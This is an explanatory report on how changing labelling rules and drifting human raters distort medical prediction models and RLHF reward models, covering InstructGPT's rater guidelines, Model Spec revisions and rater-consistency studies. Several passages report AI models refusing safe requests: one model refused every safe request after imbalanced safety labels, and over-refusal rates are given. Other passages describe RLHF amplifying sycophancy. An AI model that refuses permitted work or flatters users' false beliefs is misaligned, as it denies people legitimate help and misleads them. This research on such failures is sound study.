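Only one of the 57 papers clearly split its data by time, but the sample is small and a few years old. In a more recent review of a narrower field, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, 9 of 32 studies trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. A split by time may be more natural there because crowding forecasts are about the future.

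Some researchers can't sort records by date, because hospitals often remove or scramble the dates in the records they release. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) found that the usual tests on such data overestimate how well models predict deaths in intensive care, because a model may train on newer records than the ones it is tested on.

The overestimate can be large. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) tested six types of model on an "IV-to-oral" task, first with a random split and then on the most recent fifth of patients. Logistic regression fell from an AUC of 0.847 to 0.780, and a neural network designed for sequences fell from 0.838 to 0.743. Five of the six types got worse, and the other was barely better than guessing on either test.

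These comparisons measure the total loss in performance from ignoring time, and changes in label meaning may account for little of it. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) found that models predicting death in intensive care lost as much as 0.29 in AUC over the years, even though the meaning of the label "death" did not change. Grouping the raw measurements into broader clinical concepts reduced the largest loss to 0.06, so most of the loss came from changes in the inputs.

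### From mixed preferences to a single score

The same averaging occurs when a developer trains a reward model on preference labels from two sets of instructions. Suppose raters chose answer A over answer B 80% of the time under the old instructions but choose it only 30% of the time under the new ones. If half of the comparisons come from each period, A wins

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

or 55% of the time. Reward models usually train with the same cross-entropy penalty as classifiers, so the model fits this pooled rate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that corresponds to a win rate p is the logarithm of the odds:

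r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The old labels alone would have produced a gap of +1.39, and the new labels alone a gap of −0.85. A random test split again doesn't reveal the shift in meaning, because A also wins about 55% of the held-out comparisons.

With many possible answers, one score per answer usually can't reproduce every win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof covers hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's inputs. An unrecorded change of instructions fits this description. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares this training to an election, because Borda's rule is an old voting method. The comparisons made under the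 old and new instructions are in effect the votes of two groups, and each group's influence depends on how many comparisons it contributed. Both results assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it.

### Why optimization enlarges the gap

When the developer trains the language model on these scores, the usual aim is to maximize

average score − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. λ is the penalty weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the known solution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For two answers, this means

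new odds of A = original odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/λ)

If the language model originally gave A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1. The trained model gives A about 88% of the time, even though current raters choose B 70% of the time.

The enlargement comes from dividing the score gap by a small penalty weight. The gap of 0.20 is the natural log of the raters' pooled odds, 0.55 to 0.45, so dividing it by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. Giving A 88% of the time instead of 50% increases the average score by about 0.077 and adds only 0.033 in penalty, which is a net gain. With a penalty weight of 1, the model would give A 55% of the time, matching the pooled preference.

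The table shows the result for other mixtures, still with an even start and a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Share of labels from the old instructions | Pooled win rate of A | Score gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

When the share of old labels rises from 30% to 50%, the pooled win rate changes by only 10 points, but the trained model goes from mostly giving B to mostly giving A.

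The result also depends on how often the original model gave A. If it did so only 10% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 45%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that optimization changes little when the original model nearly always gives one kind of answer.

Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The size of the gap in scores then hardly matters. If the model is equally likely to write A or B, at least one of four answers will be A 94% of the time, and the reward model will pick it even if A scores only slightly higher. Methods without a reward model don't avoid the problem either. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that these methods assume preferences stay fixed, so a change over time looks like random noise in the labels. Their own method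 gives older labels less weight.

Shapira and colleagues found experimental support for the amplification step, though with a different bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30–40% of their test prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. When the researchers selected the best-scoring answer from larger sets, agreement became more common on those prompts. It became less common on the remaining prompts, where the reward models favored corrections.

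The full effect of a rating shift on a trained model's behavior has only been calculated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same steps for raters whose judgments shift under stress. In their example, a win rate that moves from 50% to 53% creates a score gap of 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, that gap would be enough for the favored answer to appear 77% of the time. They emphasize that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured the effect in a real system. Actual training also stops short of the ideal solution and involves far more than two possible answers.

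The penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that it can do so if the errors are independent of what people want and extreme errors are rare enough. Errors from outdated instructions are probably not independent of what people want, because they favor answers that raters have since been told to mark down.

### When a shift does little harm

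A rule change may affect only a few cases. If borderline charts are 2% of the total, the 28-point error in the example adds about half a point to the model's average error, though the error for patients with those charts is still 28 points. The shorter heart-attack window seems to have affected few cases, since it had no obvious effect on Ellis and colleagues' counts.

A shift also matters less if it doesn't change how cases rank. Suppose the new rule makes coders more willing to apply the label to any chart, but the charts most likely to get it are still the same. A hospital that uses the model to pick the 50 highest-risk patients can continue as before, while one that relies on the predicted probabilities will have to recalibrate them.

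A model can rank patients well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that ranked 152 later patients well, with an AUC of 0.88, but overestimated their risk on average and gave probabilities that were too extreme. Nothing suggests that the label's meaning had changed, but a test of ranking alone would have missed these errors.

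Even if the old and new rules rank two charts the same way, a model trained on the pooled labels may reverse them when the mix of old and new labels differs between charts like the first and charts like the second. Suppose coders label chart P positive more often than chart Q under both rules, 20% versus 10% of the time under the old rule and 60% versus 50% under the new. If 90% of the charts like P are old and 90% of the charts like Q are new, the model learns 24% for P and 46% for Q.

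Under somewhat idealized conditions, mixing preference labels with different meanings preserves the order of two answers. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if every hidden context favors the same answer, a reward model trained on unlimited data from the mixture will favor it too. Suppose new instructions reduce answer A's win rate over answer B from 80% to 60%. An equal mix of old and new labels then gives 70%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often would, after training, give A more than 98% of the time, whether it learned from the mix or from the new labels alone.

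Finally, there may be too few old labels to change the model's decision. If they make up only 5% of the borderline charts, the model learns 0.58 instead of 0.60 and still flags the chart.

When new labels are scarce, a developer may do better to keep the old ones, even though their meaning differs. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on all past data with models trained only on the latest four months or years. Using all the data worked better for about 35,000 COVID-19 patients in southwestern Pennsylvania, but using only the recent months worked better for a national dataset of 941,000 hospitalized COVID-19 patients. The models predicted death in both cases, so the comparison shows the value of more data when the label keeps its meaning.

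When a label's meaning changes, whether it helps to pool old and new labels depends on the size of the change. Suppose a developer has 90 borderline charts labeled under the old meaning and only 10 under the new one, which leads coders to label such charts positive 60% of the time on average. An estimate from the 10 new charts will typically be off by about 15 points by chance. If the old rate was 55%, pooling all 100 charts reduces the typical error to about 7 points. If the old rate was 20%, the pooled estimate will be about 24%, and the developer would do better using only the 10 new charts.

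## Revised instructions to the people who rate AI answers

AI developers revise their instructions to raters, as governments revise code books, but publish far less about the changes. The clearest documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained on preference labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes what OpenAI asked its raters to do and how the requests changed during the project.

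### What raters receive

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. A rater read a user's request and four to nine replies, scored each reply from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked the replies, and the rankings became the preference labels.

The guideline for the final evaluation defines three qualities. A helpful reply follows the user's intention and doesn't ramble. A truthful reply doesn't invent details or mislead, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should correct the premise. A harmless reply doesn't hurt people, property or the environment. The guideline also covers which quality takes priority when two conflict and when to mark a tie. In borderline cases, raters should ask which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

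Raters' labels also depended on things outside the written guideline. OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers' judgments, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, where a single answer could change how raters handled later cases without any change to the guideline.

Ouyang and colleagues amended the instructions when they found them confusing or inconsistent, when they changed the yes-or-no questions, and when they "developed a better understanding" of what they wanted to measure. Clarifying a confusing sentence helps the labels measure the same construct more accurately, but a better understanding of what to measure can change the construct itself. The older labels may then be accurate measurements of something the developer no longer wants to measure.

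### Two opposite priorities

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation priorities reflected "what we really care about". Using those priorities in training would have required deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to future work.

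In an invented example of how the two orders can conflict, a user asks for a meal plan to lose ten kilograms in three weeks. Answer A gives 21 days of meals at 500 calories a day, with a shopping list. Answer B warns that such a diet is dangerous and suggests a slower target and a visit to a doctor, but gives no plan.

| | Training instructions | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer | A | A |
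| Safer answer | B | B |
| Quality that comes first | Helpfulness | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Preferred answer | A | B |

Two raters could agree on everything about these answers and still give opposite labels.

The evaluation guideline made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not high-stakes. Medical advice counts as high-stakes, so the exception doesn't apply to the meal plan. If the user had asked for a party menu and A had contained one small factual error, A would have ranked higher under both sets of instructions. The reversal therefore affects only some comparisons. Raters marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as having sensitive content, which roughly indicates how often harm could be an issue, but helpfulness and truth can conflict in almost any request.

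OpenAI kept the training and evaluation labels apart, so the reward model learned only from the labels that put helpfulness first. Those labels may still reflect several versions of the instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues don't break them down by version.

The mismatch evidently did not ruin the model. In the final evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). Training for helpfulness seems to have improved much of what the evaluators valued. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, because it often failed to follow instructions. A stricter test would have compared InstructGPT with the same model trained on labels that put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

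### What counts as harmful or hateful

Content moderation depends on labels such as "harmful" and "hateful", whose meanings change with the policy behind them. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters marked whether a reply was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. A toxic passage can do harm in a customer chatbot, for example, but help someone train a toxicity detector. Raters instead answered narrower questions, including whether the reply denigrated a protected class or contained sexual or violent content.

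The new labels cover different cases from the old one. A list of slurs for testing a filter might not have counted as potentially harmful, but it would count as denigrating a protected class. A convincing fake news story might have counted as potentially harmful even if it contained no slurs, sex or violence. OpenAI gave the new labels new names, so the change is visible. If a later developer merged the old and new labels into one column called "harmful", the change would be hidden, as it is when researchers regroup diagnosis codes.

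The label "hateful" also depends on policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used an example policy in its experiments under which "American people are so dumb" is hateful content, while a dictionary's note on the history of a slur is acceptable. If a company decided that only insults to minorities counted as hateful, the sentence about Americans would lose that label even though its text had not changed.

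### Safety labels that go out of date

Mu and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, consider a chatbot whose developer periodically retrains it to follow updated rules. They warn that human safety labels can become outdated when guidelines change because models have become more capable or people use them differently. Fixing this often means relabeling the data or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive.

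Labels can also need replacing because the instructions were incomplete from the start. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues had raters rank replies to requests about self-harm. Some raters favored replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers give this as an example of raters falling back on their own biases when instructions leave something open. Telling raters to consider the user's location would improve new labels, but the old rankings would still favor the US number until someone removed or redid them.

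The researchers also trained a reward model on outdated safety data. They then used it to train a language model, which refused too many safe requests. Adding a score based on current written rules improved safety and reduced these refusals by 10%.

This comes close to a direct test of outdated preference labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the guideline change. Mu and colleagues don't describe how the old guidelines differed from the new ones, and the old data may have differed in other ways, such as the requests or the raters. Up-to-date human labels also led to unnecessary refusals, as the researchers found when they judged the answers of three other models themselves:

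| What the model learned safety from | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific, only helpfulness labels | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and current human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and written rules applied by an AI | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on current human safety labels refused about 15% of safe requests, so a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the labels are outdated. To isolate the effect of the guideline change, researchers would need the same raters to label the same requests and replies under each version of the guidelines, and would then train a separate model on each set of labels.

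### One percent of the labels

An earlier version of the human safety labels had caused a much worse failure. For each safety-related request, raters collected four replies and scored them from 1 to 7. A short, polite refusal scored 7 if the model should refuse the request, but a refusal should have scored low if the request was safe.

OpenAI had asked the raters to collect diverse replies but had not specified how many of the safe requests should have a refusal among their four replies. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

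These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the language model trained with that reward model refused every safe request in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score, since a model that refuses everything never produces disallowed content. The reward model had given refusals of safe requests almost the same average score as helpful answers, so refusing reliably scored well. Mu and colleagues then replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. Retraining on the corrected data produced the model in the second row of the table.

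This failure came from an imbalance caused by incomplete instructions, not from a shift over time, and every individual score may have been correct. But it shows that a small share of the labels can determine how a model behaves on a particular kind of request. The other 99% of the data contained no unsafe requests and evidently did not teach the reward model to mark down refusals. An outdated rule about refusals could plausibly do similar damage if it affected only 1% of the data, although this experiment didn't test that.

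### Rules outside the labels

To make updates easier, Mu and colleagues broke their policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply, and these probabilities contribute to the reply's score:

total score = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

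Each φ is usually the probability that one statement is true, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights so that the total scores rank sample replies as the policy requires. After a policy change, they can edit the statements or the required ranking and refit the weights within minutes on a laptop. They still have to retrain the chatbot, but the new rule applies to every reply scored from then on. With human labels, they might have to discard old data or spend much longer collecting replacements.

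The method required only 518 human-labeled replies for tuning, but it still depends on older labels because the first term in the formula comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. If those preferences reflect an old policy, the written rules have to outweigh them. The method also works better for judging refusals than for judging essay quality, which is hard to reduce to simple statements.

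### Published rules since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. When a company changes the behavior it intends, it has a reason to change what it rewards, although neither document is an instruction sheet for raters.

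OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times in under 14 months. The first four revisions in the table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and the last from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The last column contains invented examples of comparisons that each revision might affect.

| Date | Change | Comparison that might get a different label |
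|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier refusal style | A curt refusal, or a reply that explains the limit and helps with the safe part |
| October 27, 2025 | Self-harm guidance extends to delusions and mania | A reply that plays along with a delusion, or one that acknowledges only the distress |
| December 18, 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | A violent role-play scene for a 15-year-old, or a refusal to write it |
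| August 18, 2026 | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises | A reply that accepts a false premise, or one that corrects it |
| October 29, 2026 | Five core values organize the document, and most detailed style guidance goes | A reply in the formerly recommended style, or an equally accurate one in another style |

The first change could reverse many labels for refusals. Under the rules in the 2024 experiments, the ideal reply to many unsafe requests was a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help, and raters were to mark down wordy refusals. OpenAI expected safe completions to be more helpful and transparent, so a rater who follows that aim may prefer a longer reply that explains what the model won't do and offers a safe alternative. The 2024 policy was a simplified example, so this comparison illustrates the direction of the change but not how many real labels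 it affected.

Other revisions may have changed few labels. The InstructGPT guideline already told raters in 2022 that a reply should correct a false premise, so the August 2026 guidance may have confirmed existing practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the text similar in philosophy and practice before and after the October 2026 revision. The firmest prohibitions stayed the same. A rule about controlling side effects moved from the level that nobody can override in a conversation to one that users can, but Mowshowitz reports that Opus, an AI model, judged that this made no functional difference.

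Mowshowitz disagrees with OpenAI that the deleted guidance was only about style, since it included sections on being curious and loving humanity. Even if OpenAI is right, the deletion could change preference labels, because style may decide which of two accurate replies a rater prefers. The amount of rewritten text is therefore a poor guide to how many labels would change.

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. It replaced the first partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the new version relies less on rigid rules and more on principles, and that Anthropic uses it in training to generate data and rank responses. Principles can cover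 cases that nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. Mu and colleagues had raised this objection to general guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful". Two graders could follow the same principle and rank the meal-plan answers differently.

A company can also use more than one standard at a time. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it. Labels from the same month could therefore reflect different aims if they came from different projects.

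Publication dates don't reliably show when training changed. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) identifies it as the document Anthropic published the following January, so in that case training changed before publication. OpenAI published its October 2026 revision of its model guidelines before its models fully followed it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. An outsider who sorted preference labels by these publication dates could match some of them to the wrong rules.

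### The fate of the old labels

Readers can follow the Model Spec's history in some detail through the public repository for new versions that OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a similar history of its preference data, showing how many old labels it redid, discarded or kept after each change.

Mu and colleagues mention relabeling, discarding and recollecting data as possible responses, but don't say how often OpenAI uses each one. After the October 2026 revision, OpenAI said it was exploring new training methods to help its models absorb the principles. Those methods could involve new labels, new uses of old ones, or neither.

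Companies that revise their instructions may not be training on outdated labels. They may rely mainly on recent comparisons or have an AI model produce new ones from the current document. Without a record of which labels were used to train each model, outsiders can't tell how large the problem is or whether a particular model has it.

### Comparison with medical coding

In the meal-plan example, as in that of the heart attack after six weeks, a written rule reverses the label while the evidence stays the same. Labels in both fields also depend on unwritten practices. A doctor's habits affect which diagnoses reach the coder, and a researcher's answer in a chat room affects how raters apply their guideline.

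OpenAI changed its yes-or-no questions during the InstructGPT project, so raters answered some questions for only some of the prompts. A developer should treat the missing answers as unknown rather than as "no", just as a researcher should not assume that nobody had COVID-19 before it had a diagnostic code.

Relabeling should be easier for AI developers than for hospitals. If a developer has kept a request and its replies, new raters can read exactly what the first raters read, whereas a coder who returns to an old medical chart has only what the doctor chose to measure and write down. Even then, a different answer from a new rater doesn't by itself show that the rule has changed, since the raters who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

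Medicine has better independent evidence for checking labels. Researchers could compare kidney failure codes with creatinine levels to measure how far the coding threshold had moved. Raters can check some factual claims in an AI answer, but no outside measurement can determine whether a complete meal plan should rank above a safer refusal to write one, because that depends partly on what the developer wants. For the same reason, an outside measurement can't show that OpenAI's training priority was wrong and its evaluation priority right.

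A hospital can earn thousands of dollars more for one diagnosis code than for another, while a rater normally has no comparable financial stake in which answer wins. Raters may still have a reason to match the researchers' standards if agreement helps them get or keep the work. Raters' own standards can also shift without new instructions, just as hospitals' coding habits can.

Finally, the replies being rated often change along with the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers collect new comparisons of replies from their current best model before each round of training. Older labels therefore tend to belong to older models' replies, which may be shorter or clumsier. Like the note template in the hospital example, these differences could lead a reward model to apply the old standard to new replies that resemble the old ones.

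## Raters whose standards move, and AI graders that replace them

A rater can follow the same instruction sheet all year and still grade differently in December than in January. Some of the difference may be random. But if the rater has become stricter, or has started to reward a different quality, the labelling rule has changed even though the written instructions are the same.

Psychologists measure separately how well a person tells two kinds of item apart and where the person draws the line between them. This lets them distinguish a tired or careless rater, who confuses the two kinds more often, from one whose standard has moved, who may tell them apart as well as before but draw the line in a different place.

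### When the thing to be labeled becomes rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging in color from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th dot and the 351st.

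The students who kept seeing plenty of blue dots judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. Students who saw blue dots become rare called more in-between dots blue than they had at the start. Their standard had changed, because the answers moved in one direction and only in the group whose mix of dots had changed.

The effect appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common. In another version, they asked some participants to judge each color the same way every time, and offered some of these people a chance at a $10 prize for consistency. The request alone did not reduce the effect, but with the prize it was about 30% smaller on the researchers' statistical measure. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

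More complicated judgments shifted too. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw more neutral faces as threats. As unethical research proposals became rare, participants acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

AI safety raters may be in a similar situation, since they see fewer harmful replies as an assistant improves. The table uses invented numbers to show what would happen if they widened their idea of harm. They mark every clearly harmful reply as harmful in all three rows, but the share of borderline replies they mark as harmful rises from 20% to 60% in the last row.

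| Per 1,000 replies | Clearly harmful | Borderline | Harmless | Marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 300 | 100 | 600 | 320 |
| A year later, same standard | 50 | 100 | 850 | 70 |
| A year later, wider standard | 50 | 100 | 850 | 110 |

The wider standard hides some of the assistant's progress. A reward model fitted to the later labels also learns that borderline replies are usually harmful, and an assistant trained with it may start refusing requests it used to handle well. This application is an inference, because the participants in the 2018 experiments did not rate AI replies.

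Feedback can reverse the direction of the change. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran the dot task online, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analyzed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people again called more of the in-between dots blue. With feedback after each dot on whether they were right, they called fewer of those dots blue. Their ability to tell blue from purple stayed about the same in both conditions, so the dividing line between the colors had moved.

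The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say yes and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback stayed stricter after it stopped. As harmful replies become rare, raters' standard of harm could therefore narrow if a developer regularly corrects them and widen if they get no corrections.

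Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tested a finding that women who saw more and more thin bodies began to judge ambiguous ones as overweight. With 201 participants instead of the original 419, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller and not statistically significant. The design included few ambiguous images, so Clearer Thinking doesn't count the result as strong evidence against the effect. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher reported that he had reproduced the first dot experiment's results from the original data, but that his student had failed to replicate the experiment with online participants.

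Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests it depends partly on social context. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. It erred in the opposite direction from people, recognizing only 61% of the rare items and nearly all the common ones. The network learned from correct answers, much like the people who received feedback. An AI grader therefore might not develop the human bias by itself, but it could still learn it from labels made by people who have it.

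### Standards that form during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models develop tests for an AI system. The system listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each tweet. Participants graded the system's answers as good or bad, and a program used their grades to choose automatic checks.

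Two participants at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Participants also wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they had not expected. The researchers call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

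These two participants' standard did change, because an answer with two proper nouns and one common noun would have failed under their first rule and passed under their second. Labels can also hide such a change. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so those labels look stable but no longer express the rater's opinion.

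It is less clear how much of criteria drift is people moving from one real standard to another. Participants often graded with an uncertain "I guess" or "sure", which suggests that some had no firm standard. The study was also small and qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how many grades would change if people regraded the same answers.

If raters only need practice, a developer can discard their first few dozen grades and keep the rest. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because their participants changed their criteria to fit the answers they saw. If so, raters' criteria would shift again when a new model made new kinds of mistakes.

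*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) found criteria drift in two other fields, nutrition and math teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria from a prompt alone, then again after reading an AI's answer. The criteria changed, and all three groups converged on features explicitly present in the answer. Experts also responded to errors in the answer and ordinary users to gaps in it, but the language models did neither. An AI that sets its standard after reading an answer may therefore build the answer's flaws into the standard. The changes in criteria don't show how many labels would change, since a new criterion may affect only a few answers.

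### The same rater and the same reply

Raters also contradict themselves without any clear change of standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two public datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (19.9%).

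The share was 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, but some of those pairs differed in ways that could justify different scores. Among pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical. The researchers sorted these cases by their most likely cause.

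| Likely cause | Cases | Example of one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

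These results are mostly evidence that raters' judgments are unstable. They don't show raters becoming stricter or more lenient over time. The causes in the table are the researchers' interpretation.

But this instability does not simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Even so, a developer who switched to more consistent raters could get more "harmful" labels under the same instructions, and the meaning of the dataset's labels would then shift even if no individual rater's standards had changed.

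Experts are inconsistent too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Participants were not told that one human-written idea appeared both times. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a 10-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are consistent with no change.

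Individual ratings varied much more than the average did. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of noise than of a moving standard.

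Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas for the second round. The new ideas seemed to score better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That correction relies on an uncertain shift, so the tuning may still have helped. But without the repeated idea, the researchers could not have told whether the ideas had improved or the raters had become more generous.

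### Fatigue, strain and rising expectations

Some raters become less accurate during a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined the answers of 2,571 online workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into categories such as cat, truck and ship. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 workers it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

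One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder pictures do not explain the drops. These were lapses in accuracy, not changes in the workers' idea of what a cat is, and they affected fewer than 1% of workers.

In medicine, random mistakes are harder to tell from a changed threshold. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Tired radiologists may have made more random mistakes or become quicker to call a scan suspicious. A lower threshold should also have led them to catch more cancers, so specificity alone can't show which happened.

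Strain could also move many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend their days reading distressing material may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance that they choose the comforting reply by δ, the overall preference for that reply shifts by

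f × δ

For example, if 20% of the labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 points, the shift is 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the shifted preference more precisely. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem either, because raters working under the same conditions might all shift together.

This would be a change in the rater's standard, but it is still a hypothesis, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Testing it directly would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which companies don't normally publish.

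Raters may also expect more from an AI as it improves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people scoring AI agents' behavior from moment to moment as the agents learned simple games. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later penalize the same behavior because by then they expect it to pursue the goal.

The evidence consists of plots in which similar behavior received very different scores. Rising expectations could produce this pattern, but so could inattention or random variation. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether scores for the same behavior fell steadily during the session.

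Ji and Chen's method for dealing with the problem is still useful. They compared only behavior that a person had scored within the same five seconds, on the assumption that the person's standard hardly changes in that time. A general increase in strictness then cancels out. If a rater lowers every score by c, the gap between two replies stays the same:

(r_A − c) − (r_B − c) = r_A − r_B

Preference labels have an advantage over single scores because a rater who compares two replies side by side applies the same strictness to both. Comparing replies doesn't help when raters change which qualities they value. If they start to care more about brevity, for example, they will favor short replies more than they did before.

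### How AI graders apply written principles

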